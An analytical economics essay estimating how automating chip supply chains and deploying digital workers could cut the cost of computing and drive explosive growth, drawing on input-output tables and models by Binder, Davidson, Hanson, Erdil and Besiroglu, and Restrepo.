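The price a manufacturer pays for its inputs includes the cost of much of the labour behind its product. For example, the price TSMC pays for its machines covers the work of building them. This work, done at earlier stages of production by suppliers and their suppliers, is called embodied labour. Direct labour is the work done at the last stage.

Consider a computer that sells for $100. The company that assembles it spends $10 on wages and $80 on parts, and keeps $10 as profit and return on its equipment. The company that makes the parts spends 40% of its revenue on wages, or $32, and the rest goes on its own machines, materials and profit. If the materials come straight from its own mine, the calculation can stop there:

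total labour share = 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.42

Free labour in the assembly plant would make the computer 10% cheaper. Free labour at both companies would make it 42% cheaper, if they passed on the savings.

Real supply chains have many more stages, but the method is the same. Economists use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to follow each payment back through the suppliers. Eventually every dollar of the price becomes wages, tax, a return on capital, profit, or payment for something scarce such as land or ore. *The labour share along global value chains* separates direct and indirect labour in this way, counting suppliers at home and abroad.

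*Factor Incomes in Global Value Chains* divides the price of finished manufactured goods into income for workers, for tangible capital such as machines and buildings, and for intangible capital such as designs, software and brands. The World Intellectual Property Organization published figures from the same line of research in 2017. They show that in 2014 labour received about half of the price of computers, electronics and optical equipment, tangible capital a little under a fifth, and intangible capital nearly a third.

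The split between capital and labour depends on how economists measure it. The World Economic Forum's *The rise of intangible income* (2018), a summary by the researchers, warns that they may have overestimated the level of intangible income. They calculate it as what remains after paying workers and owners of tangible capital, so it can include profits from weak competition as well as returns on good designs.

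Labour's share of an AI chip's price must be far below half today. Of the $35,000 price, $25,600 is Nvidia's profit and $2,800 is its suppliers' profit. The remaining $6,600, or 19%, has to cover all the wages, machines and materials, so free labour throughout the supply chain would make the chip less than 19% cheaper if nobody's profit changed.

One half is a more reasonable guess at labour's share of the production cost, excluding these large profits. Even that may be too low in the long run, because the tables count payments for machines as income for capital, although people built the machines. If robots also built the machines, and the machines that made those machines, the saving would grow with each stage.

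### Four cases

These estimates are enough for a rough comparison of what automation could do in different parts of the supply chain. The calculation divides the yearly cost of Epoch's data centre as follows:

- **Design, 3%:** Nvidia's R&D.
- **Production, 46%:** making the chips, servers and networking equipment, and constructing the building.
- **Energy and materials, 10%:** 7% for electricity and an assumed 3% for raw materials, which the production figure leaves out.
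- **Nvidia's profit, 36%.**
- **Other costs, 5%:** Nvidia's sales and administration, and the data centre's staff, maintenance, land, taxes and water.

In this calculation, computing still uses the same chips and the same amount of each input. Automation makes each input it covers ten times cheaper, even after counting the cost of the robots and digital workers. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast. Nvidia's suppliers pass on all their savings, and the other 5% of costs don't change. The table sets today's price of computing at 100.

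| What automation makes ten times cheaper | Price if Nvidia's profit per chip stays the same | Price if chips sell for their full cost plus 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 67 |
| Design alone | 97 | 63 |
| Production alone | 59 | 24 |
| Energy and materials alone | 91 | 58 |
| Everything | 47 | 11 |

Automating everything would cut the price of computing by about half if Nvidia's profit stayed the same, and to a ninth with strong competition. In the competitive case, the 5% of costs that automation didn't touch would make up almost half of the new price, so it would become worthwhile to cut them too.

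The price would fall less if automation saved only on wages. If labour were half of each input's cost and became free, the inputs would cost half as much, rather than a tenth as much. Automating everything would then lower the price to about 70 with Nvidia's profit unchanged, or 36 with strong competition.

Making production ten times cheaper would lower the cost of computing much more than doing the same for any other single input, as Karnofsky's footnote would suggest. It could also reduce profits, since making more memory would end the shortage. But production depends most on capable robots and new factories, so it would probably be among the last inputs to become ten times cheaper.

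The table understates the benefit of automating design, because it counts only the saving on engineers and not the better chips that automated design could produce. If research led to chips that did ten times as much work at the same cost and on the same power, every price in the table would fall by a factor of ten. Automating design alone would then bring the price of an operation down to about 10, or 6 with strong competition. Automating everything would bring it down to about 5, or 1 with strong competition. Most of the potential for very cheap computing therefore comes from better chips. At the recent rate of progress, 25 to 30% a year, chips would improve tenfold in nine or ten years anyway, so automated research would have to achieve this sooner to make a difference.

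Buyers might not receive all of that improvement. The B200 is about 22 times as fast as Nvidia's V100 from 2017 but costs roughly 3.5 times as much, so Nvidia and its suppliers kept part of the gain. Faster progress would also make chips obsolete sooner. If owners had to replace their hardware every three years, the extra yearly cost in Epoch AI's model would reduce a tenfold improvement to about 6.5-fold.

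Prices could also rise before they fall. Binder expects that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers early in a robot-building boom, making physical goods more expensive for a while. Robots need chips, motors and factories, so their makers would compete with data-centre owners for some of the same supplies.

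## How fast could computers, and with them digital workers, multiply?

When the price of computing halves, the same budget can run twice as many digital workers. The total number also depends on how much computing each worker needs, and plausible estimates of this differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### From computers to workers

Most estimates start from the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match what a brain does, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. Karnofsky took his best guess from the same report.

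*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that Binder published in 2026, uses the middle figure to estimate how many workers a server could replace. A server with eight AI chips has a top speed of about 30 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a server can run all the time, so replacing one worker takes only 0.23 × 10^15 FLOP/s on average. The server can therefore replace about 130 workers, at a cost of about $3,300 per worker. Binder reckons it would pay for itself in about a week. At the $30 hourly wage he assumes, it would take nearly three weeks, but this hardly weakens his argument.

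The top speed overstates how fast the server usually runs, because it is Nvidia's advertised speed for eight H100 chips when they skip half the multiplications in a calculation, a shortcut that AI companies rarely use. Without the shortcut, the server is half as fast, and real programs often reach only a third of that reduced speed. The estimate of 130 workers would then fall to about 20.

The table below applies Carlsmith's range to a B200, which can do 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and costs its owner about $17,000 a year in Epoch's model. It assumes that the chip always runs at top speed, so the yearly costs would triple if it averaged a third of that. The last column treats the 20 million AI chips that Deloitte expects the world to make in 2026 as if they were all B200s.

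| Computing per worker | People one B200 could replace | Yearly cost per worker | People 20 million chips could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 960 | $18 | 19 billion |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10 | $1,800 | 190 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.1 | $180,000 | 1.9 million |

At the low end of the range, the chips made in one year could do several times the work of the world's 3.6 billion or so workers. At the high end, a digital worker would cost more than most of the people it replaced, so investors would have little reason to buy chips for it, and the loop wouldn't start until chips or software improved.

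Carlsmith's figures describe a brain, which an AI system need not resemble. Another way to estimate the computing per worker is to count the tokens that a language model reads and writes. A model does roughly two operations per token for each of the parameters (adjustable numbers) it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters and a digital worker processes 100 tokens a second, including its private reasoning, the worker needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. If they reach 10% of their top speed, each worker needs chips with a top speed of 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and one B200 could replace nearly 50 people. But if the job takes a model ten times as large, with ten copies checking one another, the requirement rises to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, and one B200 could replace about half a person.

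These inputs are only illustrative, as is the 80,000 Hours example in which one chip does the work of one knowledge worker at a time, which implies about 2 × 10^15. Data on actual use would be better evidence, but a company's token bill measures how much text its AI systems processed, not how many employees' work that text replaced.

Extra computing doesn't produce any workers for a job that no AI system can do. Binder says that watching Anthropic's Claude run a small store is a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand. AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but repairing an etching machine is much harder. The table therefore shows how many workers the chips could run if suitable software existed. In mines and factories, the number today is close to zero, whatever the value in the first column.

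### The loop as a small model

The loop needs only two equations. The first gives the world's stock of computing, C:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − d) + S × p

Here d is the fraction of the stock that owners retire each year, S is the yearly spending on new computers, and p is the speed a dollar buys. The second equation is the earlier one, N = C/c, where N is the number of digital workers and c is the computing each one needs.

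When spending and prices change at steady rates, the stock of computing eventually grows at the same rate as spending times the speed a dollar buys (S × p). Suppose spending rises by 50% a year and a dollar buys 27% more speed each year. The stock then grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year (1.5 × 1.27). If better software also cuts the computing each digital worker needs by 20% a year, the number of digital workers grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

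Human investors and engineers can produce growth like this without any help from digital workers. The growth becomes self-reinforcing when digital workers raise S or p. They could raise S by earning money that their owners spend on more computers, and p by designing better chips. They could also help build factories, which matters during a chip shortage. If manufacturers can't make more chips, extra spending only pushes up the price, so p falls as S rises.

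Growth can be fast without accelerating. Davidson and colleagues test for acceleration by asking what happens to a loop's output when its inputs double. If 1,000 workers can add 1,000 more in a year, and 2,000 workers can add 2,000, the workforce doubles every year for as long as this continues. If 2,000 workers can add 2,300 because they have improved their methods, each doubling takes less time than the last.

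| Effect of doubling the workers on yearly additions | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 times as many | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 2 times as many | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.3 times as many | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Small differences in the first column therefore lead to very different outcomes. In the bottom row, the doubling times would shrink towards zero, and the number of workers would become infinite in under eight years. That is impossible, so something outside the model has to limit growth before then.

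### Would the chip loops accelerate?

Davidson and his co-authors apply their test to two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the materials.

Past chip research easily passes the test, with about five doublings of performance for each doubling of cumulative research. At that rate, chips become twice as good when cumulative research grows by 15% (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15). The next doubling then requires 15% more research than the previous one, because the cumulative total is 15% larger, but the better chips run twice as many researchers. It would therefore take 1.15/2, or 57%, as long as the previous doubling. If laboratory equipment stayed fixed, so that twice as many researchers did only 1.4 times as much research, the next doubling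 would take 81% as long, and progress would still accelerate, though much less.

This calculation ignores delays. Each new chip design must be manufactured before it can run any digital researchers, and it doesn't improve the chips already in data centres. The loop might also stop after six or seven doublings, when today's kind of transistor nears its limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate on its own.

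They are more confident about chip production, at about 80%. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot or a chip factory, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That alone gives steady exponential growth, as in the middle row of the table, and any improvement the robots make to their own design would make it accelerate. Scarcer resources would slow growth, but they argue that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. This loop also has much more room to grow, since they estimate that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth.

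With the software loop included, they put the chance of acceleration at about 90%. They call their numbers very rough. They also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance must be lower. The production loop is the slowest to start, because new fabs take years to build. In one of their scenarios, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later speeds up to a doubling every few months or less.

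Falling research productivity could undercut forecasts of self-reinforcing growth, but this objection is weaker for chips than it seems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points to evidence that research productivity is falling sharply. However, the estimate that each doubling of chip research brings five doublings of performance comes from the same decades in which chip research needed 18 times as many people to maintain its pace. Productivity per researcher can fall a long way before a doubling of research brings less than a doubling of performance.

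### How fast can an economy copy itself?

A chip factory needs steel, concrete, electricity and machines, and producing those takes the same things. Computers therefore can't multiply for long much faster than the industries that supply them. In the first part of his series, Binder calculates how fast all these industries could grow together if machines did all the work. The series is the closest thing to a follow-up to Karnofsky's footnote, since Karnofsky started the project that led to it.

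The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes a single all-purpose good, which serves as both raw material and equipment:

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) / equipment

Suppose $100 of equipment makes $60 of the good each year. Producing it uses up $30 of the good as materials, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $10. The remaining $20 becomes new equipment, so the economy grows by 20% a year. If the equipment ran for twice as many hours, it would make $120 and use up $60, leaving $50 after the same $10 of replacement. Growth would rise to 50%. (If running longer also doubled the wear, it would be 40%.)

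The real calculation has the same logic but many more industries:

1. Binder starts with the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries.
2. He adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. He replaces human workers with two new industries, robots and data centres. Every industry buys computing from the data centres, and those with manual workers also buy robots. A robot costs $30,000 and does about four people's work, because it can run around the clock.
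4. He removes household consumption and exports, so that all output goes back into production.
5. He finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, without any of them running short of inputs.

In symbols, the last step looks for the largest g that satisfies:

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

The list x gives each industry's output. The tables A, D and K give, respectively, the materials, replacement equipment and total equipment needed per dollar of output. The solution g is the maximum growth rate, which John von Neumann worked out how to calculate in the 1930s. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles every 0.69/g years, and a rate of 0.56 a year means 75% growth each year.

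Each row of the table adds a complication to the row above. Doubling times are in brackets.

| | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock | Every machine always running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
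| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

The middle column allows for maintenance and other stoppages, while the last assumes there are none. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. He gets broadly similar results when he repeats the simplest version of the calculation for eighteen OECD countries, so the answer doesn't seem to be specific to the United States.

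Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Even if they consumed less, there would be no workers for the extra factories. The last row uses a standard economic rule for how much people would save when returns are very high. In a later article, Binder gives a simpler version in which half of output is reinvested and the economy doubles every 20 months. He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years.

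### How sturdy are these rates?

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate with plants staffed around the clock falls by less than half, from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy still doubles in 18 months.

Construction delays matter about as much. The fourth row assumes that, on average, six months pass between spending money on a building and being able to use it. Builders spend the money gradually, so this corresponds to about a year of construction. Fabs take longer, at 19 to 38 months, but even if every building in the economy took four years, the doubling time would rise only from about 13 months to 17, before counting the extra cost of mining.

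Energy may be the weakest part. Binder finds that there isn't enough oil to build much more than one further copy of today's capital stock, and that burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. If all energy came from solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. But four hours of storage won't last through a night. Ember's design for steady solar power in Las Vegas stores about 17 hours' worth, so an economy that ran mostly on solar power would probably double more slowly than Binder estimates. With nuclear power the rate would be 0.50, if companies could build reactors on that scale.

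All of this assumes that the economy already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%.

### The years before the first doubling

The second part of the series models the change from today's economy to that one. It holds consumption at today's level and calculates how quickly each industry can expand, given its existing plants and what the other industries need from it. Machinery and metals could double within months, because rich countries now make so little of them relative to their size. Electricity takes the longest, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

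Since everything needs energy, energy output is a reasonable measure of the whole economy's size. With plants staffed around the clock and no construction delays, energy output could double in 2.4 years. If new capital took half a year to become useful and half of output went back into production, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next 2.3. A one-year delay and a reinvestment rate of 30% would stretch the first doubling to nearly seven years. Under the most plausible combinations of these assumptions, it would take four to five years.

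The number of robots would grow from almost zero to tens of millions within a few years. Starting small would delay growth surprisingly little, because the automated part of the economy grows so fast that its initial size soon stops mattering much. In a simplified version of the model, an economy that invests 13% of GDP a year in automated industry doubles its output in about five years, while one that invests 0.1% takes about twelve.

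These timelines start on the day machines can do all the work. They assume that investors immediately start moving money into machinery, which seems optimistic. But an economy already building robots and data centres in large numbers before that day would have a head start.

### Production methods built for machines

The calculations so far use only 2017 production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets methods change, but only using technology that exists or once existed. Its central estimate of the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

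Some of the gain comes from doing without things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder considers this the safest of his adjustments. He is less sure about replacing durable equipment with cheaper, shorter-lived versions. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense in a stable economy, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine will be a tiny fraction of the capital stock for most of its life, so a cheap one that wears out early may be better value.

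Returning to old production methods would also speed up growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, and the maximum growth rate, calculated with free labour, has more than halved since 1947. If robots and computing can replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could be better than a modern one with five workers and a lot of equipment. But Binder can compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the decades, and the old methods help more with steel and aluminium than with computers, because AI chips did not exist in 1947.

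Delays matter more at these speeds. If equipment becomes useful only after a delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. With a half-year delay, an economy that could otherwise grow at 2 a year manages only 1.1. Doubling a to 4 raises the actual rate to just 1.7. Past a certain point, shortening construction helps more than making production more efficient.

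The third part also makes the very strong assumption that AI removes all the time spent on permits and regulation, even though mines and chip factories can face local opposition. The estimate of four to eight months is best read as what machines and materials would allow, rather than as a forecast.

### A second estimate, with acceleration

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, similarly estimates that fully automated robot factories could initially copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts and both estimates assume that machines can do all the work.

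Binder's basic calculation holds technology fixed, so the doubling time stays the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink as robots and factories improve. They guess that resource shortages won't stop this, because people have so far got around them through efficiency, substitution and better mining.

A reply to their essay goes further and argues that no physical law requires a solar panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. Some plants, such as duckweed, double in a few days using sunlight. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it gives little idea of how long engineers, human or digital, would take to build a factory that copies itself as quickly.

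### Are chips the exception?

The replies to Binder disagree most sharply about chips. One reader wrote that, with today's technology, doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. A chip factory is much harder to copy than a steel mill, and it depends on a few suppliers with long waiting times.

Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that the reader was asking how fast things could grow from what exists today, whereas he had calculated how fast they could grow once industry had organised itself for growth. In that economy, chips are a small share of the capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and producers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail and that one could be hidden inside a larger sector.

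His first point is right about costs. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and all electronics 6.4%. But an input with a tiny cost share can still stop production, as T-glass shows. The model can't rule this out, because it assigns each detailed industry the equipment needs of the broader group it belongs to. It therefore treats a chip fab like an average electronics maker, although equipment accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost of an advanced wafer.

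The point about lead times is arithmetically correct, but the capacity that must be under construction rises quickly with the lead time. If output is to double every year and new capacity takes four years to build, chipmakers must have 15 times their current capacity under way (2^4 − 1). With a two-year lead time, they need only three times as much. If all the world's advanced chip plants were worth $500 billion, the unfinished projects would come to $7.5 trillion with the four-year lead time and $1.5 trillion with the two-year one. A fast-growing world could probably afford either, but someone would have to place the orders years before the demand appeared, and chipmakers have been reluctant to take that risk.

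Companies already report the shortage the critics have in mind. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply, not power. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* adds that even a perfect analyst would have to wait until real wafers were made to see how defects arise.

ASML's plans give a rough idea of the pace. The wafer capacity that it ships should rise by about 45% in 2027, and at that rate shipments would double every 22 months. A B200 chip is also about 22 times as fast as a V100 from eight years earlier and has two logic dies instead of one, so each die has become about 35% faster every year. If both trends continued and memory kept up, the total computing power of the chips made each year could grow by about 96% annually, which is almost doubling. On Micron's forecast,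 memory shipments will grow more slowly than that, although AI chips could take a larger share of them.

Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips are hard to make in much larger numbers, and that manufacturers could build many more factories for older kinds. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made without EUV machines, does between a quarter and a third of the work of a B200 for the same area of silicon, and it needs more than twice as much electricity per operation. Using such chips would be expensive, but far better than waiting for EUV machines. It would still take a great many older lithography machines, which ASML also struggled to supply in early 2026.

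How much the shortage matters depends mostly on c, the computing per worker. The United States has about 160 million workers. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, replacing them would take about 17 million B200s running at top speed, which is less than the world's output of AI chips in 2026. At 10^17, it would take 1.7 billion chips, more than 80 years of output at the 2026 rate. Binder's view of chips is reasonable at the lower figure but untenable at the higher one, at least until the technology improves. In the same reply, djbinder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth substantially. He doesn't expect that to last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

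The critics therefore seem right about the first few years, because fabs, memory and lithography machines can't double every year under anything like current plans. Binder's case is stronger over a decade or more. Nothing in a fab looks impossible for a fully automated industry to copy, and chips would slow the whole economy only if they became much more expensive than they are now.

### What full automation assumes

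Every growth rate in Binder's tables depends on machines doing all the work in mines, power stations, construction and factories. That includes assembling lithography machines, though automating medicine or law would hardly affect the calculation. If ASML could produce lithography machines only as fast as it trained human assemblers, and it trained 30% more each year, its output would take more than two and a half years to double, however quickly robots built everything else.

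Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people is what limits the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, but they still consider a large expansion plausible. They think manufacturing capacity is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. If the world made 20 million B200 chips in 2026, doubled its output every year and ran every chip at top speed, the total by then would be about 1.4 × 10^33. Their ceiling is about 700 times higher, so it doesn't rule out annual doubling.

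Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder more or less agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He adds that they may be right, but that their prediction is about technology rather than economics.

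## What would cheaper computing mean for economic growth?

Economists estimate what an input adds to growth from two numbers, the share of the economy's income that goes to it and how fast its quantity is growing:

growth of output = (share₁ × growth₁) + (share₂ × growth₂) + … + growth of productivity

If computing earns 2% of all income and its quantity grows by 30% a year, it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Even if the quantity nearly doubled every year, it would add less than 2 points. That would be a large increase for a rich country used to growing at 2%, but it is far below explosive growth, which usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more. Computing can cause explosive growth only if its share of income rises a great deal.

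The share is still small. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) puts American spending on information-processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024, or 1.7% of GDP. The share has probably risen since then. Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter were about $460 billion at an annual rate, nearly as much as the American total for 2024, although Nvidia sells worldwide.

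### Half a century of cheaper computers

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, as cited in *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024). Even if this is a continuously compounded rate, which would mean a drop of about 41% each year, computing became around 10^17 times cheaper. Yet American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen by the same factor.

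In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but it showed up there in the 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that the use of computers, software and communications equipment added about 1.1 percentage points a year to American growth from 1996 to 1999, roughly twice as much as in the early 1990s. This use and faster progress in making computers together explained about two-thirds of a one-point rise in productivity growth. With David Byrne, they later found that information technology's contribution to growth in output per hour fell from about 1.5 points a year in 1995–2004 to about 0.6 in 2004–2012.

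Computers could improve so much yet add so little to economic growth because their price fell almost as fast as their quantity grew. If buyers get 30% more computing each year at a 20% lower price, their spending on it rises by only 4%, which may be no faster than the rest of the economy grows. Computing's share of the economy then stays at 2%, and so does the weight that growth accounting gives it.

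Growiec and colleagues divide the inputs differently, grouping computer programs with human thinking, since both supply instructions, and machines with human muscle. By this accounting, digital software was the second-largest contributor to American growth from 1968 to 2019, after human skills. They predict from their framework that growth will become about ten times faster once software can do all the thinking, but the historical data can't confirm this.

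### When computers do the work of people

The historical record comes from a period when computers mostly helped people do their jobs. Labour earns more than half of all income in most rich countries. If computers could do those jobs themselves, much of that income could go to computing, and the growth rate of computing would have far more weight in the formula.

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built this change into a standard growth model. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, and a computer that is cheap enough can also serve as a worker. His formula for steady growth is:

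growth = (t + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here t is the growth of general technology, n is human population growth, and p is how fast computer prices fall. The weights h, m and k measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. The division accounts for reinvestment, where extra output pays for more machines that produce still more output.

Hanson sets t at 1% a year, n at 1.5% and k at 0.5, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years. At first, the weight of human labour (h) is 0.25 and the weight of computers (m) is 0.02. When machines can do every job, the 0.25 moves from h to m. The last row of the table uses the slower recent progress in AI chips, whose speed per dollar rises about 27% a year. The growth rates compound continuously.

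| What computers can do | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | 4.3% | 16 years |
| All jobs except some reserved for humans, with a weight of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| All jobs | 45% | 18 months |
| All jobs, with slower progress in chips | 32% | 26 months |

The fall in computer prices is the same in the first three rows. It adds less than 1.5 points to growth in the first row and about 40 in the third, so the effect of cheaper computing depends mostly on what the computers can do.

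Some of Hanson's assumptions are cautious. In his model, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, and technology doesn't advance any faster in a richer economy. In a variation where technology improves with experience, even a small shift from human to machine labour makes growth accelerate without limit. But he also makes the optimistic assumptions that machines never wear out and that the economy can build them instantly, which isn't true of chips.

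He also cited his own extrapolation from economic history, which gave 2025 as the median date for a change to an economy that doubles every year or two, though he acknowledged that the date was very uncertain. World output still takes 20 to 30 years to double, but this is only weak evidence against the model, which doesn't predict when machines will be able to do every job.

### How cheap does a digital worker have to be?

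Karnofsky's argument needs a link between the price of computing and the rate of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, provide one. (Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, funded their paper.) In their model, investors put money into digital workers and ordinary capital, technology stands still, and a digital worker is as productive as an average American one. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

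c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The cost of the hardware and electricity for one digital worker is c, and s is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker and 2023 hardware prices, c is an estimated $15,000. An economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, which is normal in Western countries. If machines wore out at 30% a year, it would have to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

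A more recent figure is the $38 billion cost of Epoch's data centre, which holds half a million chips. That is $76,000 per chip, including its share of the building. If it takes 10^15 FLOP/s to do one person's work, a B200 at top speed can replace nearly 10 people.

| Computing per worker | Capital cost per worker | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | $79 | 0.5% of output |
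| 10^15 FLOP/s | $7,900 | 13% |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | $79,000 | 64% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $790,000 | More than all output |

The amount of computing each digital worker needs therefore matters more than any property of the hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly conclude that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 computing prices if a digital worker needs 10^16 FLOP/s. Automating manual work would also require robots, which would add to the cost of each worker, though cheaper chips would reduce it.

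Their model also implies that growth is proportional to s / c^0.7, so halving the cost of a digital worker would make the economy grow about 1.6 times as fast. In the earlier estimate, automating the whole supply chain cut the price of computing to 47% of today's with Nvidia's profit unchanged, which would make growth 1.7 times as fast. With strong competition, the price fell to 11%, which would make growth 4.7 times as fast. The actual gains would be smaller, because factories also need time to copy themselves, but these figures suggest that Karnofsky's loop could matter a great deal in an economy already running on digital workers.

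The model keeps c fixed no matter how many digital workers investors try to buy, so it can't represent a chip shortage. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this and call it a toy model. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Making computing 100 times cheaper

In Hanson's model, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's, computers can replace people completely. The effect is smaller if computing can only partly replace the other inputs. The two-input formula used earlier for the price of a computer also works for the whole economy. The table shows the effect of making computing 100 times cheaper when it starts at 2% of all costs, and when digital workers already account for 50%.

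| Elasticity of substitution | Output if computing starts at 2% | Computing's new share | Output if computing starts at 50% | Computing's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% higher | 0.2% | 3.3 times as high | 9% |
| 1 | 10% higher | 2% | 10 times as high | 50% |
| 1.5 | 39% higher | 17% | 30 times as high | 91% |
| 2 | 3 times as high | 67% | 50 times as high | 99% |

In the first row, where the elasticity is 0.5, the price of output falls to (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98)² = 0.964 of what it was, so the same people and resources can produce about 4% more. Computing becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, and further price cuts would barely raise output. When the elasticity is above 1, buyers switch to computing so readily that its share of spending rises, which makes each further price cut worth more than the last.

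At 27% more speed per dollar each year, a hundredfold fall in price takes about 19 years. The 4% gain would then add only 0.2 points a year to growth, while the thirtyfold gain would add about 19. (The table holds other technology and the supply of other inputs fixed, so reinvestment would increase these gains.)

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole are below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. These estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them, so they give little idea of the elasticity between a human worker and software that can do the same job.

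### If computing can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), who advises Anthropic on economics, asks what happens to such an economy in the long run. He assumes that AI can do any job, including physical work, given enough computing, and that the amount of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that live performance and hospitality might be supplementary.

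His main result is that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If they left one bottleneck entirely to people, output would stop growing there while everything else became plentiful, so it would pay to move some computing to it. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in computing)

Q is the world's computing, and A is the output per unit of computing. Each worker counts as the amount of computing needed to do the same job. Computing and labour used to multiply each other's value, but now their contributions add up, so doubling Q nearly doubles output once Q is large.

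If AI also does scientific research, growth is higher:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A β of 3 would fit estimates for the whole American economy, and computing that grew by 30% a year would then raise output by 40% a year.

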